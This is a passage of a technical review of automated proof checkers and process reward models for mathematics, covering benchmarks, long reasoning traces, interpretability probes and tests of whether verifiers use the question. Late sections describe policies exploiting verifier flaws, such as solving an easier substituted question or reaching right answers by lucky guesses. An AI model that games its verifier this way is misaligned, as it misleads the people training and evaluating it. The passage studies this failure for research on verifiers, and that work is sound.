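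GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three solvers, more easily than errors by Gemini. This fits the idea that stronger solvers make subtler mistakes. But only four of Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were fully correct, and every step that relies on a mistake also counts as wrong, so a verifier that notices a serious early error can easily mark the later ones.

Models scored higher when they checked solutions more carefully. When Pandit and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label every step instead of only naming the first error, its score for finding that error rose from 69.7 to 75.7. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120B's score for labelling steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote among several brief judgments barely helped the smaller gpt-oss-20B.

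The researchers also found that models usually labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had solved correctly, and took this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison favours checking, because a verifier that approves every step will label 60% of them correctly if 60% of the steps are correct.

### Proof checking in 2026

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini check each Hard2Verify solution eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This found around 90% of the wrong steps. The figure isn't comparable with GPT-5's F1 because it leaves out false alarms, which increase with every run.

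Their method rewrites a proof as small modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, then checks each module separately. In one example, a proof showed that a set couldn't contain both d and −d, then wrongly assumed that this meant all the set's nonzero members had the same sign. Isolating the later argument made this mistake easier to see. Over eight runs, the method found about as many wrong steps as asking the model directly, but raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.

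Research mathematics was harder. On 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs. The researchers used the stronger GPT-5.5 for 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In one run, it found 54% of these errors when asked directly and 66% with the new method, a difference of only about three errors. With either approach, about three quarters of its objections matched a referee's.

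In other tests, the judge decides whether a whole proof is correct, which is easier than locating a mistake. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on incorrect ones. On olympiad problems, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often.

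These verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. One strict prompt made judges reject many correct proofs and reduced GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3 points. Combining twelve judgments from eight prompts raised Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% to 85.2% on one benchmark, so its weakness came partly from how the researchers had prompted it.

Access to a correct solution also makes judging a proof easier. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) finds that a judge with a reference solution does not need to be a strong model to give pass-or-fail verdicts. *LemmaBench* (2026) reports that mathematicians found language-model judges reliable on proofs of research-level lemmas. A judge has much less to keep track of in a self-contained lemma than in a full paper.

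Models remain less reliable at assigning partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into solutions from a US olympiad and asked 20 models to grade them from 0 to 7. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with the human grades. The test has only 48 solutions, and the inserted errors may differ from those that models make.

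### General reasoning models and trained PRMs

General reasoning models now check hard mathematics better than the public PRMs do. On ProcessBench, o1-mini led Qwen's best PRM by about 10 points. On Hard2Verify's first-error test, GPT-5 led the same PRM by 32 points, and the open gpt-oss-120B led it by 23. Qwen3-14B matched the PRM with about a fifth as many parameters and no special training as a verifier.

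Training on step labels may still be useful despite this result, because the two groups differ in other ways. The Qwen PRMs started from 2024 models and score a solution without writing any reasoning, while the newer judges can write thousands of tokens before deciding. Comparing a current reasoning model before and after training on step labels would show how much the labels help, separately from progress in the underlying models.

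Public PRMs seem to have advanced more slowly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found Qwen's PRM from January 2025 to be the strongest overall in its ProcessBench comparison, and attributed this to Qwen's much larger supply of step labels. The paper's own method beat Qwen's PRM by 4.2% on MATH.

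## Verifiers scoring the long traces of reasoning models

Most PRMs were trained on short solutions that go straight to an answer. The long traces of reasoning models include checks and retractions, so they differ in style from that training data even when the mathematics is similar.

### Choosing among five next steps

In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide four ordinary mathematics models and three reasoning models. At each step, the guided model wrote five candidate continuations, each ending at a blank line, and continued from the one that the PRM scored highest. The table shows accuracy in percent, first for one unguided attempt and then with guidance. MinervaMath is a set of quantitative problems.

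| Policy | Type | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | MinervaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | Ordinary | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | Ordinary | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | Ordinary | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
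| gpt-oss-20B | Reasoning | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |

Guidance helped the ordinary models in all twelve comparisons. The largest relative gain was about 75%, for DeepSeekMath on MinervaMath, but the model started so low that this was only 8.5 percentage points. Dontsov and colleagues report that guidance consistently failed to help the reasoning models and lowered their accuracy by up to 14%. Eight of the nine results fit this claim. R1-Distill-Llama on OlympiadBench contradicts it with the second-largest relative gain in the table, unless that figure is a misprint.

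The reasoning models often had less to gain from guidance. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B solved 74% of problems in one attempt and 75% in at least one of four, so further attempts seldom produced new right answers. Mathstral, by comparison, went from 40% to 58%. A lack of good alternatives could explain why guidance didn't help the reasoning models, but not why it would lower their accuracy. A PRM with meaningless scores would leave accuracy unchanged on average, because picking one of five candidates at random is equivalent to writing only one. Accuracy would fall only if the PRM's scores systematically favoured worse steps.

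Some of the drops are too small to show this. Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20B lost 1.2 and 2.0 points on MATH-500, but a single run on 500 problems has a standard error of about two points. R1-Distill-Llama's loss of 4.6 points is stronger evidence, especially since the model had room to improve. It solved 65% of the problems in at least one of four attempts.

However, its unguided accuracy of 54% looks low. In *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a similar 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 89.6% on MATH-500 after further reinforcement learning. A length limit that cut off many traces could explain the low score. If so, guidance might change accuracy by making traces shorter or longer, regardless of the quality of the steps.

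Splitting traces into steps at blank lines may also put the PRM at a disadvantage. In a long trace, the text between two blank lines may be half a calculation, or a remark such as "let me check that", which is neither correct nor incorrect. *Beyond the First Error* compared splitting at blank lines with splitting at words that signal reflection, using traces from a small model distilled from R1. Qwen's PRM chose a correct answer for 33.3% of AIME 2024 problems with blank lines and 36.7% with reflection words, a difference of one problem. The PRM was scoring complete solutions in that test, so the result is weak evidence about choosing between fragments midway.

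### Choosing among complete solutions

The results are less negative when a PRM chooses among finished solutions. *Is PRM Necessary?* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM to solutions by two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. With 64 candidates, the PRM's choices were exactly as accurate as a majority vote for both models on all three competitions: 86.7% on AIME 2024, 76.7% on AIME 2025 and 83.3% on CNMO 2024.

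Feng and colleagues conclude that PRMs add little or nothing for strong reasoning models. But the solutions the PRM chose were about 6 to 13 points more accurate than a single attempt, so its scores did carry information about which solutions were right. Majority voting is a strong baseline when a policy usually succeeds. The PRM was also larger than the 7-billion-parameter version that Dontsov and colleagues analysed.

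Each policy did slightly better when judging its own solutions. With 64 candidates, QwQ's choices reached 90.0% on AIME 2024 and 80.0% on AIME 2025, one more problem than the majority vote on each benchmark. On hard problems, self-scoring could fail completely. For one CNMO problem, QwQ accepted 55 of its 64 solutions, of which two were right. R1 accepted 39 of its 64, of which ten were right. Feng and colleagues take R1's higher precision as a sign of more reliable self-evaluation, but R1 had also solved the problem more often, in 19 attempts to QwQ's three. For both models, the accepted solutions were right slightly less often than the full set of 64, so neither model judged its solutions better than chance on this problem.

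Verifiers also have trouble with mistakes that the policy later corrects. *Beyond the First Error* tested three PRMs on solutions that all reach the right answer, some with no mistakes and others with corrected ones. The table shows the share of solutions that each PRM judged correct.

| PRM | No mistakes | Mistakes corrected later |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
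| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |

Layout alone is unlikely to explain these gaps, since the two sets differ mainly in whether the solution contains a mistake. Part of the cause is therefore how PRMs treat errors and repairs.

Qwen's high acceptance rates may be partly due to leniency. In long traces, it passed 97% of the correct steps, but 37% of the steps it passed were wrong. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 0.77. Judging by the other PRMs' results, a verifier that passed every step could have scored as high as 0.76.

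These tests all use mathematics. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, which also covers code and general reasoning, with annotated traces from QwQ, R1 and similar models.

### Predicting scores from early layers

Dontsov and colleagues suspected that Qwen's PRM relies on surface style when it scores reasoning traces. To test this, they fitted linear probes, which are weighted sums of a network's activations at one layer, to predict the PRM's own score for a step. They took 12,000 steps from each policy, fitted a probe at every layer on five sixths of the steps, and tested it on the rest. They measured accuracy with R², which has the same formula as explained variance.

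R² started near zero for ordinary solutions and rose mainly in the second half of the network, but for reasoning traces it was already above 0.6 at the second layer and continued to rise. Early layers can do little mathematical reasoning, so Dontsov and colleagues infer that the PRM scores these traces by shallow pattern matching.

A probe shows that a layer contains enough information to predict the score, but not that the PRM computes the score from that information. The prediction may also reflect a harmless difference between kinds of step. Suppose half the steps in a set of traces are exploratory and average 0.3, while the other half belong to a final write-up and average 0.9. If scores within each half have a standard deviation of 0.2, a probe that detected only the kind of step would have an R² of 0.69. The PRM could still rank exploratory steps well against one another, and guidance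 depends on that ranking because all five candidates continue the same text. As with critics, a measure that pools states from many problems doesn't show how well the model ranks alternatives at one state.

Long traces could also raise R². If each trace has 100 steps, 12,000 steps come from only 120 traces. Dividing the steps at random would put parts of nearly every trace in both the fitting data and the test data. A probe could then recognise the problem from its vocabulary and predict that trace's typical score. Keeping all steps from one problem in the same set would prevent this.

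### Features typical of reasoning traces

To see which patterns the PRM might be using, Dontsov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder describes an activation vector x with a small number of features. Its encoder converts x into a long list of feature strengths y, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list. The standard training loss is

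$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |y_i|$$

Here x̂ is the rebuilt vector, and λ sets the penalty for using features. Researchers then look at the text that activates a feature to guess what it represents. Dontsov and colleagues used a variant that directly limits the number of active features to about 60 out of 32,768.

At layer 15, they compared each feature's average strength on reasoning traces, a_R, with its strength on ordinary solutions, a_O:

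$$\text{preference}=\frac{a_R}{a_R+a_O}$$

A preference above 0.7 means the feature is at least 2.3 times as strong on reasoning traces. Fifty features passed this threshold consistently across models and datasets. Ten responded to mathematical expressions, vocabulary or typical phrasing, and the other 40 to whitespace, punctuation, special characters and similar details. Dontsov and colleagues conclude that the PRM relies on style instead of evaluating the mathematics.

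The selection method doesn't support that conclusion. It selects features that distinguish two kinds of text, and layout is one of the most obvious differences between them. Even a PRM that judged every step perfectly would have to read line breaks and punctuation, so its internal layers would represent them, and the same method would find the same kind of features. Finding these features doesn't show that they affect the score. Dontsov and colleagues could have tested this by switching the 40 features off and checking whether the scores changed and the PRM chose better steps, but they report no such intervention. Their evidence also comes from one PRM, as they acknowledge.

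The ten mathematical features don't show that the PRM evaluates content, either. One responds to words such as "remainder", "slope" and "perimeter", which appear in wrong solutions as often as in right ones. Rewording a solution without changing its mathematics tests reliance on style more directly.

### Autoencoders may favour surface cues

Sparse autoencoders may also be more likely to find formatting than reasoning, whatever the network computes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, explain why with a simplified model. Suppose the word "wait" adds 1 unit to the activations in a single direction. The reasoning signal also has a total length of 1, but it varies between traces and is spread over 100 directions, with about 0.1 in each. The sparsity penalty reduces every strength by a fixed amount, say 0.3, and sets anything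 smaller to zero. The autoencoder then keeps 0.7 of the word's signal but, by their bound, recovers less than 0.3% of the squared length of the reasoning signal. They prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the strongest features.

Ma and colleagues then tested features that earlier methods would label as "reasoning" features because they activate more strongly on reasoning text. They took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

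Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each feature, Gemini wrote text without reasoning that was meant to activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning in ways meant to keep it inactive. They classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. Their standard is strict, because the search for counterexamples could run for ten rounds and a feature that partly tracks reasoning could still fail.

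These experiments used general language models, not PRMs, so they don't show how Qwen's PRM works. But they make the count of 40 out of 50 much less informative, because comparing reasoning traces with other text tends to pick out surface features even in models that reason well. Reasoning may also be spread across many features that the method can't isolate.

### Changing features inside a PRM

*Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether particular features affect a PRM's scores. The researchers looked for features associated with wrong steps that receive high scores. In one example, a PRM gave a score of 0.973 to a step that required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5.

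Song and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on two PRMs, Math-Shepherd and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They labelled steps by hand and selected features whose strength differed between wrong steps with high scores and all other steps. To adjust the score of a new step x, their method sets a selected feature to each of its typical values z, reruns the rest of the PRM, and averages the results:

$$\hat R(x)=\sum_z R(x;\,f=z)\,P(z)$$

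R(x; f = z) is the PRM's score when feature f has the value z, and P(z) is how often that value occurs in the data. The adjusted score therefore no longer depends on how strongly the step activated the feature. The next table shows accuracy in percent before and after the adjustment, using beam search with four partial solutions.

| Policy | PRM | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Math-Shepherd | 40.1 → 43.7 | 55.1 → 58.0 |
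| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen | 46.6 → 48.6 | 60.9 → 62.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Math-Shepherd | 48.3 → 51.7 | 78.1 → 80.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen | 53.9 → 56.4 | 80.1 → 82.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Math-Shepherd | 77.0 → 80.3 | 96.8 → 97.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen | 78.1 → 80.6 | 96.5 → 97.0 |

Accuracy rose in every case, by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. The adjustment lowered the scores of high-scoring wrong steps by about 0.04 on average and left the scores of other steps almost unchanged. Adjusting randomly chosen features had almost no effect on either group, so the selected features influence the scores.

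It is less clear what those features represent. Song and colleagues describe them as stylistic patterns that annotators happened to reward, but selected them for their association with scoring errors, not with style. Some of the labels may also be wrong. The 2025 preprint gives two more examples of solutions said to contain high-scoring errors, but both solutions are correct as printed. One concerns a hyperbola with asymptotes y = 2x − 3 and y = 17 − 2x that passes through (4, 7). The printed solution correctly puts its foci 2√5 apart.

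Song and colleagues measured the gains in accuracy against known answers, so the gains don't depend on these labels. However, the comparison with random features covers only changes in score, not accuracy. Showing that random adjustments don't raise accuracy would rule out a general benefit from averaging several altered scores.

None of the three policies was a reasoning model, so the results don't show whether the adjustment would help with reasoning traces. A direct test of Dontsov and colleagues' explanation would be to apply the adjustment to the 40 formatting features while the PRM guides a reasoning model.

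### Training verifiers on long traces

Another remedy is to train a PRM on the kind of text it will score. Zou and colleagues trained ReasonFlux-PRM on about 10,000 long traces paired with their final responses. The label for each step combines its similarity to the final response, a quality judgment by GPT-4o, and its coherence with the previous step. Each trace also gets an overall label, which measures how often another model succeeds when following the general strategy extracted from that trace.

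These labels measure a step's similarity to the final response, which can differ from its correctness. A sensible attempt that the policy later abandons may score low because the final response leaves it out, and a step that shares a mistake with the final response can score high.

Zou and colleagues tested PRMs by using each one to select 1,000 training examples from 59,000 traces. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B on the selected examples and measured its accuracy.

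| Selection method | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.7 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM, whole trace | 33.3 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen's 72B PRM, final response only | 36.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| Human selection | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 40.0 | 84.8 | 47.5 |

ReasonFlux-PRM selected the best training data, despite being much smaller than Qwen's PRM. Zou and colleagues argue that existing PRMs are poorly suited to thinking traces, but selecting data with Qwen's PRM still worked far better than selecting it at random. When Qwen's PRM scored only the final responses, its results improved by just one AIME problem, four MATH-500 problems and three GPQA questions.

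Zou and colleagues also note that ReasonFlux-PRM's scores separate R1's traces from Gemini's more clearly than the Qwen PRM's scores do. This is weak evidence that ReasonFlux-PRM detects quality, because a verifier that detected only each model's style could also separate them.

Both PRMs also helped in reinforcement learning when Zou and colleagues combined each one's scores with a right-or-wrong reward. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 50.2% on AIME 2024 after training with the right-or-wrong reward alone, 51.2% with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM added and 54.6% with ReasonFlux-PRM added. On MATH-500, it scored 89.6%, 92.8% and 94.8%, respectively. A PRM trained on ordinary solutions can therefore help train a reasoning model, at least when combined with a reliable outcome reward.

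*Beyond the First Error* keeps correctness as the label and gives credit for repairs. OpenAI's o1 judged each step of long traces, and people who checked its judgments agreed with 96% of them. Long traces also make labels from sampled continuations less reliable, because a continuation can repair a wrong step. To correct this, *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* has a language model read the rest of the trace and mark a step as incorrect if the policy later fixes a flaw in it.

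The PRM trained on o1's labels judged steps with an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.77 for Qwen's PRM. When it chose among 64 complete solutions by a model that writes long traces, accuracy on MATH-500 was 81.6%, compared with 77.6% for Qwen's PRM. A version trained on o1's labels also outperformed one trained on the same solutions with sampled labels.

The labels after the first mistake seem to contribute only part of this gain. In a smaller experiment on MATH-500, removing them lowered accuracy with 64 candidates from 79.2% to 78.0%, and adding more solutions to replace the lost labels restored it to 79.2%. Training the verifier on long traces may therefore matter as much as how it treats repairs.

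*Beyond the First Error* also includes a test much like Dontsov and colleagues', in which the PRM picks one of eight candidates at every step. The specialised PRM's lead over Qwen's PRM was much smaller here. It scored 75.0% against 73.8% on MATH-500, a difference of six problems out of 500, and was ahead by one problem out of 30 on AIME 2024. Training on long traces has so far improved the choice between complete solutions more clearly than the choice of the next step.

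## Verifiers scoring solutions without the question

Dontsov and colleagues suspected that Qwen's PRM responds to formatting more than to mathematics. Researchers can test what a score depends on more directly by changing part of the input and seeing whether the score changes. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with several parts of the input, including the question, in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They concluded that verifiers mainly reward coherent solutions and depend little on the question.

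### Changes to the question and the solution

The experiments used four verifiers: two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an ORM and a PRM based on Llama-3.1-8B. The Skywork models ranked solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a strong mathematics model, and the Llama verifiers ranked solutions by a much weaker Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A PRM's score for a solution was its score for the last step.

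The researchers deleted the question, swapped it for one from another problem, or replaced its numbers with random ones. They also cut the solution, removing the first half of its steps, the second half, or everything but the final answer. They never reordered the steps.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath. Skywork's PRMs chose among 16 solutions and the Llama verifiers among 8.

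| Input to the verifier | Skywork 1.5B | Skywork 7B | Llama ORM | Llama PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy alone) | 64.4 | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 67.4 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 67.2 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question swapped | 65.4 | 64.5 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| First half of steps removed | 65.5 | 66.4 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Second half of steps removed | 64.6 | 65.5 | 32.6 | 29.7 |

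Two printed averages for Skywork 7B (64.7 with swapped questions and 64.5 without the second half) don't match the benchmark scores they summarise, so the table gives recalculated values.

Deleting the question lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.0 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as a minor effect. It looks larger as a share of each verifier's gain over the policy alone. Skywork's PRMs lost 19% and 7% of that gain, and the Llama verifiers lost 29% and 23%. The Skywork losses could be noise, but the Llama ORM's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.7% to 68.6%, a loss of about 80 of the 1,319 test problems, which is too many to be chance.

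The Llama verifiers also scored unfinished solutions fairly well. When the second half of each solution's steps was removed, the ORM kept 75% of its gain and the PRM kept 60%, even though the remaining text contained no final answer. This suggests that their scores partly predict whether a solution will succeed, as a value model's would.

Xu and colleagues also measured how far each change moved the scores of the smaller Skywork PRM, using 32 solutions per problem from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of the three changes to the question, deleting it moved the scores least, swapping it moved them more, and changing its numbers moved them most, especially on GSM8K. Of the cuts to the solution, leaving only the final answer moved the scores most. These comparisons use the absolute difference between the old and new scores, so they don't show whether a score rose or fell. The direction matters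 because a correct solution becomes wrong when its question changes, and a good verifier should then lower its score sharply.

Removing the question changed how the solutions were ranked, even though it had little effect on accuracy. On MATH-500, the rank correlation between scores with and without the question was at most about 0.6, where 1 would mean an identical order. Many of the changes probably swapped one correct solution for another, which doesn't affect accuracy. The correlation rose with the number of candidates, and Xu and colleagues infer that rankings are more stable in larger sets. But part of that rise would occur even if the true correlation stayed the same. For normally distributed scores with a true correlation of 0.6, the expected rank correlation is 0.48 with four candidates and 0.57 with 32.

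### A coherent solution to another problem

Xu and colleagues distinguish between a solution that is internally consistent and one that is correct for the question asked. A solution is internally consistent if its calculations are right and each step follows from the earlier ones, but it can still solve a different problem. The table gives three wrong solutions to the baker problem, in which 4 trays hold 12 rolls each, the baker sells 30, and 3 neighbours share the rest.

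| Solution | Can a reader find the error without the question? | Does comparing numbers with the question reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 15 = 60 rolls, 60 − 30 = 30 left, 30 ÷ 3 = 10 | No | Yes |
| 4 × 12 = 48 rolls, 48 − 30 = 18 left, 18 ÷ 3 = 6 each, so 18 − 6 = 12 remain after the first neighbour's share | No | No |
| 4 × 12 = 46 rolls, 46 − 30 = 16 left, 16 ÷ 3 ≈ 5 | Yes | No |

The first solution would be correct if each tray held 15 rolls. The second uses all the right numbers but answers the wrong question. Checking its arithmetic won't help a verifier reject it, because the verifier has to identify each neighbour's share as the required answer.

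### Recovering a deleted question

A verifier that understands questions perfectly could still do well without them, because solutions often repeat the question. Let x be the question and y the solution. The best possible score without the question averages over all the questions that the solution might have been written for:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid y)=\sum_x \Pr(x\mid y)\,\Pr(\text{correct}\mid x,y)$$

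If the solution makes the question obvious, Pr(x | y) is close to 1 for that question, and deleting the question loses almost no information. In the example Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the question is how many positive whole-number divisors 196 has. Anyone could judge the solution without seeing the question, because the solution repeats it almost word for word before factoring 196 into 2² × 7² and arriving at 9.

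Deleting the question also does little harm if the policy rarely misreads it. All the candidates in best-of-N respond to the same question, and if none of the wrong ones solves a different problem, the verifier can find every error by reading the solutions alone. A weak policy may misread questions more often, which could be one reason the Llama verifiers lost more accuracy, though they also had more to lose.

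Deleting the question therefore can't show whether a verifier understands it. Swapping the question or changing its numbers is a better test, because the solution then conflicts with the question the verifier is given. If the example asked about 200 instead of 196, the right answer would be 12, and a verifier that inferred the old question from the solution would still be wrong to accept 9. PRM-BiasBench, a later benchmark of altered solutions, also removes and swaps questions.

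The results of swapping the questions count against the claim that these verifiers judge only internal consistency. A verifier that did so would give a solution the same score whatever question came with it, so swapping would not lower its accuracy. Instead, both Llama verifiers lost their entire gain, the larger Skywork PRM lost nearly all of its gain, and the smaller one kept about half, which amounts to a single point. A perfect verifier would also lose its entire gain, because it would reject every candidate as an answer to the new question and have to guess among them.

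Xu and colleagues count agreement between question and solution as part of consistency, so they see the harm from swapping as support for their conclusion. But this broader definition makes consistency nearly the same as correctness, because a solution whose steps follow from the question and from one another is correct. The distinction matters only if a verifier checks agreement superficially, for example by looking for the same topic or numbers.

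The experiments can't rule that out. A verifier could notice most swapped questions from the change of topic, and most changed numbers by comparing digits. Neither check would catch the baker solution that ends in 12. A stricter test would keep the story and numbers but change what the question asks for. Deleting the question and every restatement of it would show how much verifiers recover from the solution. Xu and colleagues left the question in place when they removed early steps, where restatements are common.

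### A verifier trained to compare problem and answer

A newer experiment combines deletion and swapping in a task where the verifier has to use the problem. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) studies the translation of word problems into formal logic, which a separate program then solves. Much like a coherent solution to the wrong problem, a translation can be valid logic and give the expected verdict but state a different problem, for instance because one comparison is reversed.

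Their verifier is a 27-billion-parameter language model that reads the problem and the translation, and its score is the probability of answering "Yes" rather than "No". The researchers trained it on labels from a program that checks whether a translation is logically equivalent to a reference. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random faithful translation scores higher than a random unfaithful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

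The verifier's AUROC was 0.960 with the right problem, 0.781 without the problem, and 0.532 and 0.576 in two tests with a wrong one. Like the Llama verifiers, it kept much of its ability when the problem was deleted but lost nearly all of it when the problem was mismatched. The AUROC of 0.781 shows that many bad translations look suspicious even without the problem. If Singh and colleagues had only deleted the problem, they might have underestimated how much the verifier used it.

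The researchers also trained the verifier on 732 translations that they had corrupted with small changes, such as a reversed comparison. This raised AUROC only from 0.956 to 0.961, so the corrupted examples added little to what the verifier had learned from ordinary translation errors. The result doesn't carry over directly to PRMs for mathematics, because a translation can be judged only against its problem, whereas a verifier can find many errors in a worked solution by checking the calculations alone.

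### Lucky guesses and near misses

A score can also follow the final answer more closely than the reasoning. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* while working on Group Causal Counterfactual Policy Optimization, a training method meant to reward sound reasoning. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write several solutions to each of a set of math problems from GSM8K and MATH and programming tasks from HumanEval. They checked each final result with a symbolic solver or a test run of the code. Human raters, using arithmetic checkers and code execution, separately rated the validity of the steps from 0 to 1.

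The researchers then sorted the solutions into four groups, illustrated here with the baker problem.

| Group | Reasoning | Final answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near ideal | Valid | Right | 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18, 18 ÷ 3 = 6 |
| Near miss | Mostly valid | Wrong | 4 × 12 = 48, 48 − 30 = 18, 18 ÷ 3 = 5 |
| Lucky guess | Invalid | Right | 4 × 12 = 46, 46 − 30 = 18, 18 ÷ 3 = 6 |
| Fully bad | Invalid | Wrong | 4 + 12 = 16, 30 − 16 = 14, 14 × 3 = 42 |

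They compared GRPO's right-or-wrong reward with the scores of two PRMs, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on PRM800K and R-PRM-7B. The rewards correlated much more strongly with whether the final answer was correct than with whether the reasoning was valid. Lucky guesses scored about as high as sound solutions, and near misses scored about as low as completely bad solutions.

For GRPO's reward this is true by definition, since it depends only on the answer. The PRM results are more informative, but the low scores for near misses aren't necessarily a fault. A near miss must contain an error, because if every step were valid and the answer followed from them, the answer would be right. A PRM that finds the bad division in the baker example should score that step low, and taking the minimum of the step scores would then give the whole solution a low score.

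The high scores for lucky guesses are harder to defend. Wang, Guo and colleagues argue that PRMs inherit a bias towards outcomes because their training data are usually filtered by final answer. That explanation doesn't fit the PRM trained on PRM800K, because people labelled its data by judging individual steps. A simpler explanation is that it missed the errors. In ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the same data usually missed the errors in Omni-MATH solutions that reached the right answer through flawed steps.

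The rule for combining step scores also matters. A discriminative PRM of this kind scores each step from the text up to that point, so a right answer at the end can't raise the score of an earlier bad step. If the solution's score is its lowest step score, a solution that reaches the right answer by luck scores high only if the PRM gives the faulty step a high score. If the solution's score is the last step's score or the average, a convincing final line can make up for a low score on the faulty step.

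Rewarding lucky guesses may make training less effective. *PRIME* (2026) compared rewarding all correct answers with rewarding only those whose reasoning a judge, gpt-oss-120B, found consistent. The stricter reward raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 43.2% to 47.1% for Qwen3-14B-Base. The paper attributes the difference to lucky guesses, though the judge may have improved training in other ways.

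### Why ordinary tests can miss the difference

Correct final answers and valid reasoning usually go together. Suppose 100 solutions include 70 near-ideal ones, 22 fully bad ones, five lucky guesses and three near misses. A score based only on whether the final answer is correct would have a correlation of 0.79 with valid reasoning. With 25 solutions in each group, the correlation would be zero.

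The same problem affects tests of whether a verifier uses the question. The table describes a hypothetical verifier that finds every internal error but ignores the question. It shows how many solutions this verifier would correctly accept or reject in each of four sets of 100.

| Test set | Right | Wrong, with an internal error | Wrong, but coherent for another problem | Verifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
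| Familiar subject | 70 | 27 | 3 | 97% |
| Harder or unfamiliar subject | 50 | 47 | 3 | 97% |
| Questions that are easy to misread | 50 | 20 | 30 | 70% |
| Familiar subject, questions swapped | 0 | 27 | 73 | 27% |

The verifier would fail on questions with unusual wording or easily overlooked conditions, even though it would appear from the first two rows to generalize perfectly to harder problems or a new subject. A policy is more likely to solve the wrong problem coherently on such questions. Reinforcement learning could make these solutions more common, because a policy could earn a high score from this verifier by replacing a hard question with an easier one and solving that correctly.

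## A verifier tested by rewording, corruption and reinforcement learning

A policy trained on a verifier's scores learns whatever raises them, which can include exploiting the verifier's mistakes. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari and colleagues first looked for such mistakes by editing existing solutions, then trained a policy on the scores to see what it would learn. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They used the lowest step score as the solution's score for the Qwen PRM and the last step score for the Skywork PRMs.

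### Edits to fixed solutions

Their benchmark, PRM-BiasBench, pairs solutions from ProcessBench with versions edited by GPT-4o. Of the eight kinds of edit, four keep the meaning. The others remove the question, make it conflict with the solution, or add a false assumption to a step. In the baker problem, for instance, the first step might become "Assuming that each tray holds more than 20 rolls, 4 × 12 = 48 rolls", with the rest of the solution unchanged.

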